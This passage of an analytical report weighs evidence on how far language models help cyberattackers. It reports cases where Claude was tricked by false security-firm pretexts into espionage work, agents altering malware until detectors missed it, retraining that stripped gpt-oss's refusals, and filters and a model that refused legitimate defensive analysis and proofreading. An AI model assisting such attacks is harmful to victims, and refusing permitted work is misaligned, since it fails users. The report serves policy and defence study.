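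The Meta experiment had a weaker design because everyone worked without the model first. Some of the novices' improvement could have come from an hour's practice. But some volunteers were short of time in the second stage, which would have made the model look less useful. None of the novices completed a whole attack in either stage.

RAND describes its estimates as generally not statistically significant, but the model may still have had an effect. Suppose each group had 40 novices, and 50% of those with AI finished the easiest challenge, compared with 32% of those without. The 95% confidence interval for that 18-point gap would be about −3 to 39 points. A trial of that size could easily miss a benefit that would matter a great deal across thousands of would-be attackers.

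AI helped the RAND novices most on the first questions of each challenge. RAND interprets this as "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to get started. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These speed figures are less reliable than the completion rates, because they cover only people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished.

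Safeguards reduced the benefit somewhat. Half of the RAND participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. Che and colleagues found that models rarely refused when asked for an attack one harmless-looking step at a time.

In the Meta and RAND experiments, novices seemed to gain more than skilled people. Che and colleagues tested only novices, and the weaker performers closed 47% of the gap to the best ones. Some of that could be regression to the mean, since people who do badly once tend to do better the next time, whatever help they get. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) reports a similar narrowing in reverse engineering, where novices with AI understood programs about as well as experts did. However, AI was least useful for finding vulnerabilities, because it raised false alarms.

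Results from Hack The Box's contest, in which teams chose whether to use agents, suggest the opposite. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained a lot from AI agents, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. Perhaps chatbots help beginners learn, while setting up and supervising an agent takes more skill.

Newer agents need much less supervision. When Sperisen and colleagues gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code in 2026, their instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they intervened only when a process got stuck. The agent solved all the challenges for less than $20. A novice who could install Claude Code might therefore gain far more than the participants in any of these trials did, but no published trial appears to have tested this.

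### State-backed and other skilled attackers

States already had skilled hackers, so the main question is how much more they can do with language models. The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations, of which a handful succeeded.

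The group's operators picked the targets and persuaded Claude to take part by pretending to work for security firms. Copies of Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People approved the move to an actual attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours before and after a human review lasting two to ten minutes.

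Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. If people did only the remaining 10% to 20%, the same staff could in principle run up to five to ten times as many operations. This upper limit assumes that Claude's work was as useful as a person's and that nothing else limited the group. Claude's results sometimes included passwords that didn't work or public information labelled as secret, so the operators had to check them.

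The campaign relied mostly on ordinary security tools that anyone can download. A well-funded state group could probably have attacked the same organisations without AI, though it would have needed more people or more time. Nobody outside the group knows how many break-ins it would have managed that way.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later espionage, including a campaign that Anthropic links to Russia. The campaign targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The attackers had AI agents check whether security products could detect their malware. If one could, the agents changed the malware until it was no longer detected. This could be a substantial advantage, because attackers normally have to spend time and money getting around a new detection. But Anthropic says only that attackers could outpace defenders this way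 "at least in theory".

A Chinese-speaking group in the same report used Claude to search for flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock. One of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though a model can report flaws that don't exist or can't be exploited. The group also confirmed in its own lab several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

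Two members of this group were undergraduates, but both were studying computing and one had interned at a security company. They were better prepared than the novices in the trials, so the case is limited evidence of what novices can do. The group targeted about fifty organisations in several countries, but the intrusions its members carried out by hand were all against victims in China.

OpenAI's claims about its own models are more restrained. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports finding no evidence that the company's models had given attackers new tactics or "novel offensive capabilities". One case from that period involved phishing, or deceptive messages, by a group whose targets included Taiwan's chip industry. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, mostly covers scams and influence operations.

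OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than it seems, because an attacker who can do the same things five times as often gains a lot without any novel capability. Anthropic also says that none of the operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new kind of technique, and that the change was in the cost of the labour.

### Criminals and lone attackers

If AI lets one person do the work of a team, criminals and activists should be the clearest examples. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who used Claude against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in spring 2026. The activist tracked 42 targets and gained access to at least 14. Claude helped develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw, and the exploit worked on at least four websites. Claude also helped build a search engine for looking up people in the stolen data.

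It seems unlikely that one unskilled person could have done all this in a short campaign without AI. But it is unclear how skilled the activist was. The activist built tools to find and use other people's stolen AI accounts, which suggests some experience. An investigator who sees only the finished tools may find it hard to tell how much the activist knew, how much the model supplied, and what the activist would have done alone.

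Financially motivated criminals seem to have gained mainly in speed. Anthropic investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. In one case, the suspects took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. In another, they went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

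Some of this automation didn't need a language model. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used a standard scanning tool to find passwords left inside them, which criminals could do before AI agents existed. Anthropic says the attackers often seemed not to understand their victims' systems themselves, so agents probably made more difference after a break-in, when the attackers had to make sense of an unfamiliar system.

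Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) provides the clearest sign that criminals are using AI to find new flaws. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit in an attacker's hands that it believed AI had helped develop. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular administration tool, and the criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but their mistakes probably hindered them.

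Google warned the tool's developers, who fixed the flaw. This "may have prevented" the attack, according to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. The case is therefore good evidence that criminals are trying to use AI in this way, but it shows little about how much damage they can do with it.

It is also unclear which model the hackers used, so nobody can say whether special training played a part. Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit* reports that Google thinks it unlikely that they used Claude Mythos, and beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* quotes Fortune as saying that Google doesn't believe they used Gemini either.

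### What 832 banned accounts can tell us

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. This sample gives a better idea of ordinary misuse than a few striking cases do. The share of accounts the paper rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

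Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks. About two-thirds used it to help write malware, while only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it to move from one machine to another inside a network. Over the year, use shifted somewhat towards work inside networks attackers had already entered.

The rise in risk ratings is hard to interpret as uplift. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of it. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample may not represent all misuse. The rating adds together the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, and does not predict whether an attack would succeed. Someone who had Claude write dangerous malware but never deployed it could still get a high rating.

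Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least-skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This small gap suggests that skill has become less of a barrier. But the figures only count techniques that attackers used a model for, and they don't show how well any of them worked. Without similar figures for unskilled attackers who had no model, it is also hard to know how much wider the gap used to be.

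### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On 30 October, before Binance had published its findings, Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* that the suspects were North Korean hackers. The article also quoted a commentator who saw the theft as the start of a wave of AI hacking.

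A few days later, Binance gave a different explanation. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the attackers used fake recruitment and one of Binance's own AI tools. *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that they had tampered with a download for software developers, and that the company's AI tools helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets.

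The AI in this case belonged to the victim. The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

The theft therefore shows that an AI tool with access to a company's systems can be useful to an intruder, much like a hijacked administrator's account. It provides no evidence that the attackers had a skilled hacking model of their own. The whole $6.3 billion also shouldn't be counted as harm caused by AI, because the attackers spent months on the operation, had other ways into the company, and might have reached the engineers' devices without the tool. The tool's contribution to the loss was close to zero if they would have done so, but could have been nearly all of it if the tool was their only route.

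### Do attackers need the strongest models?

Anthropic says that the hacking operations in its September 2026 report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that it found no malicious hacking with its stronger models, Fable and Mythos. This could mean that the safeguards on the stronger models worked, that attackers had less access to them, or that attackers didn't need them. But one Russian-speaking criminal went after about thirty AI companies in four days, partly to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and failed.

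Cheaper models are becoming good enough for many attacks. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, August 2026) reported tests by XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing. In these tests, mid-tier models such as the open-weight GLM-5.2 could complete moderately complex hacking tasks that similar models had struggled with six months earlier.

A low price can make up for a lower success rate. Suppose a strong model succeeds in 60% of attempts, and a model that costs a tenth as much succeeds in 20%. An attacker could make ten attempts with the cheaper model for the price of one with the strong model, and would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that failures don't alert anyone.

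XBOW's results come from tests, so they don't show that criminals have switched to these models. But if criminals ran open-weight models on their own computers, the companies that publish most of the threat reports wouldn't see it. Skilled attackers have the most to gain from cheap models, since they can set up the software around a model and recognise when an attempt has worked. Novices may do better with a mainstream product that works as soon as they install it.

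### Has anyone attacked with a model trained on hacking exercises?

There appears to be no documented case of criminals or states attacking someone with a model known to have been specially trained on CTF exercises or exploit data. Where investigators identified the attackers' model, it was a general-purpose one such as Claude. The attackers either wrote their own scaffolds or downloaded public ones such as PentAGI, which automates many of the steps in an attack.

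The Chinese-speaking group came closest to using exploit data in this way. Its agents kept a growing collection of notes about vulnerabilities and looked up earlier proofs of concept when they studied a new product. The agents consulted this material as they worked, but Anthropic does not report that the group trained a model on it.

It is hard to know how much the lack of a known case means, because an attacker with a privately trained model would have no reason to announce it, and a victim would see the attack but not the model. Attackers also might not bother to train one, since they can already get useful help from a general model by lying about their purpose or using a stolen account, and they get its upgrades without doing any training. A private model would appeal more to someone who wanted to avoid refusals and monitoring, or who needed to repeat a narrow task very cheaply.

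The developer of a general model may also have trained it on hacking tasks without disclosing this, in which case attackers could already be benefiting from such training without doing any themselves. But Anthropic does not give the exact version of Claude used in each case, and it says at least one Opus model had no deliberate cyber training. We therefore can't tell from these attacks how much CTF or exploit training contributed.

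### The case for doubt

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the most thorough sceptical study. It used a collection of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of underground forums and chat channels to examine how criminals were adopting AI. It found little disruption to the technical side of cybercrime. People who were already skilled used AI for routine programming instead of copying code from elsewhere. Beginners got little from it because they could already download ready-made scripts.

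If a beginner can buy a working attack tool, a model that can write one adds very little. Hughes and colleagues found that people learned hacking not only through instruction but also through friendships and a sense of belonging, which a chatbot doesn't replace. AI had made more difference to fraud that was already highly automated, such as manipulating search results, running fake social media accounts and some romance scams.

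Their other main argument is that bottlenecks outside hacking limit how much AI can help criminals. Criminals also have to turn stolen data into money, deal with customers and avoid the police, and much of that is dull work unrelated to hacking. Suppose a crime takes a gang 100 hours, 40 of them spent breaking in, and AI makes the break-in ten times as fast. The total falls to 64 hours, so the gang can commit about 1.6 times as many crimes. Speeding up the break-in further would barely help, because the other work would still take 60 hours.

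Agents may be starting to ease some of the other bottlenecks, though. In Anthropic's cases, attackers also used AI or other automation to sort stolen data, set up phishing sites and create fraudulent accounts, but people still chose the victims and decided how to make money from them. Hughes and colleagues' results date from March 2026 and leave out states and serious organised crime. Their study looked at forums, where beginners are easier to find than skilled groups that work in private, so it and Anthropic's reports may both be accurate about different people.

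The early doubts about autonomous attacks now look less justified. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. Later models have repeatedly carried out such attacks in tests, and Anthropic describes criminal operations in which agents worked for hours or days with little supervision. This evidence undermines the claim that agents can't do the work, but not the argument that attackers could have done much of it without agents.

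Threat reports have biases in both directions. Anthropic says its September cases are notable examples rather than typical misuse, so they probably exaggerate what the average attacker gains. But a company can report only the misuse it detects on its own service, which leaves out careful attackers and anyone running an open-weight model.

The companies also have commercial interests. Hughes and colleagues argue that alarming claims about AI make the technology seem more powerful, attract investment and encourage regulation that favours large firms. Anthropic's 2025 report ends by recommending AI for cyber defence, which Anthropic sells. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese attackers used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. It also urges the United States to speed up its work on AI for attack and defence,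 which Booz Allen, a government contractor, could be paid to do.

A company can have an interest in a report's conclusion and still be right, and it also has reasons not to advertise that spies used its product. Evidence that outsiders can check would help most. Anthropic's 2025 report names no victims and gives no technical traces that other investigators could look for, so readers have to trust the company about both the attack and how much of it the AI carried out. The 2026 report is easier to check because it publishes technical traces for several groups and notes that Microsoft had separately described the method the Russia-linked attackers used to reach hotel guests.

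Microsoft's account supports the claim that those attacks took place, but it can't confirm how much of the work Claude did, because only Anthropic and the attackers have those records. Estimating uplift would also require knowing how quickly the same group worked before it had AI, and Anthropic has not published such a comparison for any group in its reports.

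## Should hacking training data and the models trained on it be released?

Academic teams have probably done little harm so far by publishing small training sets, because attackers can already get more help from general-purpose models. The case for release is weaker for strong models and large collections of exploit tasks, because nobody can take them back and defenders need time to fix the flaws such models find. Developers also tend to judge a release by how much it adds to the models already available, so many small increases can add up to a large rise in hacking ability.

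### The case for teaching models to attack

The fullest argument for building such models is in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a position paper whose lead author also led Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo. It starts with the economics of crime. Attacking one company used to take a lot of expert labour, so criminals either concentrated on a few rich targets or ran the same crude tool against thousands. An agent can tailor an attack to each of those thousands, and the attacks can be profitable even if most of them fail. If an attempt costs $2 and one in 1,000 succeeds, each success costs $2,000, far less than many ransoms.

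Zhuo and colleagues expect attackers to build hacking agents whatever AI developers do, and expect safeguards to fail. They conclude that defenders need hacking agents too, so they can find flaws before attackers do.

The position paper argues for building hacking models but does not recommend releasing them. It proposes testing each version's hacking skill and using the result to decide where the model may run. The attacking agents would stay inside audited cyber ranges, and developers would release only defensive agents trained on what the attacking agents had found. It may be hard to separate defensive agents from attacking ones, since an agent that is good at finding flaws can already do the first part of an attack.

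In the ethics statement of the CTF-Dojo paper, Zhuo and colleagues argue for openness, calling open research with "thoughtful safeguards" essential to strengthening defence. They also concede there that their approach lowers "the technical barrier" to training powerful hacking agents. They released their code and data-processing pipeline. The two papers are compatible, because CTF-Dojo's best model solved only about a third of its test puzzles and would presumably fall into a low tier under the later scheme.

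### Would attackers build these models anyway?

Further training can remove the safeguards on open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss additional reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and it kept its general ability.

But published data could help attackers build hacking models sooner and more cheaply, even if they would eventually build them anyway. The position paper itself lists obstacles to training a good hacking agent. Records of complex real attacks are hard to get, labelling security data takes expertise, and most agents have not learned to use specialised security tools. If these obstacles are what hold attackers back, public training data would remove some of them for everyone. CTF-Dojo needed only 486 transcripts, and Normann and colleagues' final training runs cost $121.

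Even a weak model could be harmful, because a criminal could profit from one that rarely succeeds if it costs almost nothing to run.

No known attacker has used a model specially trained on hacking exercises. Publishing the data mostly makes such models cheaper to build, and criminals have so far shown little sign of wanting them. That could change if hosted models become harder to misuse.

### Would defenders find the flaws first?

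Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a repair and users install it. Suppose an agent finds 200 flaws in a program whose maintainers can repair 50 a month, so the last repair arrives after four months. If attackers get an equally good agent on the same day, they have up to four months to find and use the same flaws, and longer against users who are slow to update. With a six-month head start, the maintainers could finish the repairs first, though users who hadn't installed them would still be exposed.

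Agents may speed up the repairs too, as Zhuo and colleagues hope. They can't make a hospital take its systems offline to install them.

The delay is likely to be worst for neglected software. The position paper predicts that attackers will go after embedded systems and obscure, barely maintained web services. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, defends openness by saying that open-weight models let more organisations check their own programs, including old ones that get little attention, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Such checks help an owner who can repair or disconnect the program, but if nobody maintains it any more, a newly found flaw may be more useful to an attacker.

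### How much has to be public for outsiders to check it?

Public data has made some checks possible. While building CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues found and reported four errors in pwn.college's public archive. They also listed their training puzzles, so outsiders can see that some came from the same competition as some of the test puzzles. Nobody outside Anthropic can check in this way whether Mythos Preview was trained on hacking tasks.

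However, many checks don't require a full release. Checking for contamination requires the list of training tasks, and checking for cheating requires the transcripts, but neither requires the trained model. A developer could show the list and transcripts to selected reviewers. Repeating the training does require the tasks and verifiers, but no independent team appears to have done this for Cyber-Zero or CTF-Dojo, even though CTF-Dojo's code is available.

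Tasks with a working verifier should also stay useful for longer than transcripts. A weak model's transcripts soon add little to a stronger model's training, whereas the stronger model can still practise on the tasks by making its own attempts. A developer worried about later misuse therefore has more reason to hold back exploit tasks than old transcripts. Xiaomi has published about 1,000 vulnerability tasks, although the kind it describes only requires triggering a flaw, not exploiting it.

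### Judging a release by what it adds

OpenAI released the ordinary version of gpt-oss in 2025 and withheld the versions that Wallace and colleagues had trained to be as dangerous as possible. The researchers described their methods only in outline, and judged that the benefits of sharing them outweighed the help this might give attackers. They concluded that releasing the ordinary version would add little risk, because the extra training had barely improved the model's hacking and its biology scores were close to those of other open-weight models.

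Marginal risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models. Absolute risk is all the harm people could do with the model, including harm they could have done another way. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases.

The researchers compared gpt-oss with three open-weight rivals on biology, but on hacking they compared it only with o3, a closed model that OpenAI considered well short of its "High" risk level. The hacking scores suggest that gpt-oss was not very dangerous as a hacking tool, but they don't show how much risk it added beyond the open-weight models people could already download.

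Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single release decision. If a model is no better at hacking than one that is already freely available, withholding it takes away its benefits and prevents little harm.

The measure works badly when every developer relies on it. Suppose each developer will release a model if it scores no more than five percentage points above the best open-weight model on an exploit test. Six releases could raise the best score from 20% to 50%, and every one would pass. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any clear jump, and say developers should consider absolute risk too.

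One remedy is a fixed ceiling on hacking ability, above which no developer releases a model even if a rival is close behind. This works only if nearly every developer keeps to it, because one who ignores the ceiling can make the same ability available to everyone.

### Kimi K3 and the gap to closed models

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model after the launch and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

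They compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that had been best at hacking in June, and with the strongest American models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the American average on the first measure:

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
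| ExploitBench: complete exploits, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 |
| The Last Ones: step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company in one of ten attempts. The best closed models had succeeded in six or seven. Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks because it kept track of its progress and recovered better from failed approaches, but its vulnerability research did not lead to a confirmed security impact.

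The assessment was preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests the two institutes could run, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

The table probably exaggerates the gap for an ordinary user. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards, which customers can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. People who run the model themselves can retrain it to remove any remaining refusals.

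It is unclear why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's output, may explain it. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If the accusation is true, Kimi K3 might have picked up coding ability from their output without training on many exploits, but this is only a hypothesis.

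According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier, and about as well on cyber ranges as one released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before similar ability becomes available without the same safeguards. In the example of the 200 flaws, four months would be just enough to write the fixes, leaving users no time to install them.

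Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

### Removing the hacking data before release

Moonshot took a different approach with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026, removing security-related data from two stages of training but keeping the general coding tasks. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the in-house test Moonshot used to measure the effect. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model had three attempts at each task to run its own code on the target.

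A version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. This is the closest any developer has come to comparing a model trained with such data to one trained without it, and no such comparison exists for other leading models. But it covers all kinds of security data, so it can't isolate the effect of CTF exercises.

Allowing three attempts makes the effect look smaller. If every task were equally hard, the two scores would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 54% and 43%. By either measure, most of the skill remained, presumably because it came from programming practice and other general training.

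So a public set of hacking exercises might add little to a model this strong. But people who download K3.1 Pro could use public exploit tasks to restore some of what Moonshot removed. No one seems to have published a test of how much they would recover or what it would cost.

Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a marginal test despite the word "absolute", because it compares the new model with the best existing ones. Maier reports that Moonshot places K3.1 Pro behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The limit therefore rises whenever a closed developer releases a better model. The test also treats closed models as if they were as available to attackers as downloadable ones, although closed developers can filter requests and ban users.

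The steps between open-weight releases can also be large. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on Moonshot's test and that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. K3.1 Pro therefore did not raise the best open-weight score on this test. But if Kimi K3 had the best open-weight score in July, that score rose by more than 50 points in about three months.

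Tests by the British institute, AISI, support Moonshot's claim that it stayed behind the frontier. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, found that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new cyber ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest range. Moonshot was still behind the frontier by roughly the same number of months, but the cyber capability of models that anyone could download had grown a great deal.

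### Special access for defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models closed and let some defenders use them with fewer restrictions than the public. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model in its November 2026 launch announcement. Fable is generally available with strong cybersecurity safeguards, while security organisations can apply to use Mythos. OpenAI supplies what it calls frontier cyber models to security firms.

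Developers also have to control access inside their own companies. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model then in development. It strengthened the protection of the model's weights, began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, and paused internal projects that did not yet meet the new security rules. OpenAI argued that such models should help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers do.

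Tiered access gives defenders a head start, but competition can shorten it. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. By early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good and that the defenders' promised lead was disappearing faster than expected.

Safeguards can also hinder the people they are meant to protect. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models. The models' filters blocked them because the logs contained many real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, finds the blocking infuriating and fears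 that restrictions meant to make people safer may do the opposite. Claude Fable 5 also refused to proofread Willison's article about the incident.

The incident is good evidence that filters can block legitimate defence and that defenders can use an open-weight model instead. It is weaker evidence for releasing models with special hacking training, because Hugging Face needed help reading logs and got it from a model that was months behind the best closed ones.

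Prior approval might have solved the problem too, but a company would need it before an attack began. Small firms may not think to apply, and a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may find it hard to prove they are a defender. Approved accounts would also attract thieves.

### A draft export rule in China

In October 2026, China proposed export controls that could affect some of this material. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the draft adds 40 technologies to China's control list, 23 of them in AI. According to AsiaOne, the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and altering malware, and restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. The public had until 15 November to comment.

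These categories describe what a technology does, so it is unclear whether they would cover a set of hacking exercises or transcripts. The draft also exempts AI technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, so a Chinese team that had already published something like CTF-Dojo's pipeline would probably be exempt. This exemption is realistic, since an export ban can't recall files that people have already downloaded, but it means the rule can only affect material that developers have kept private.
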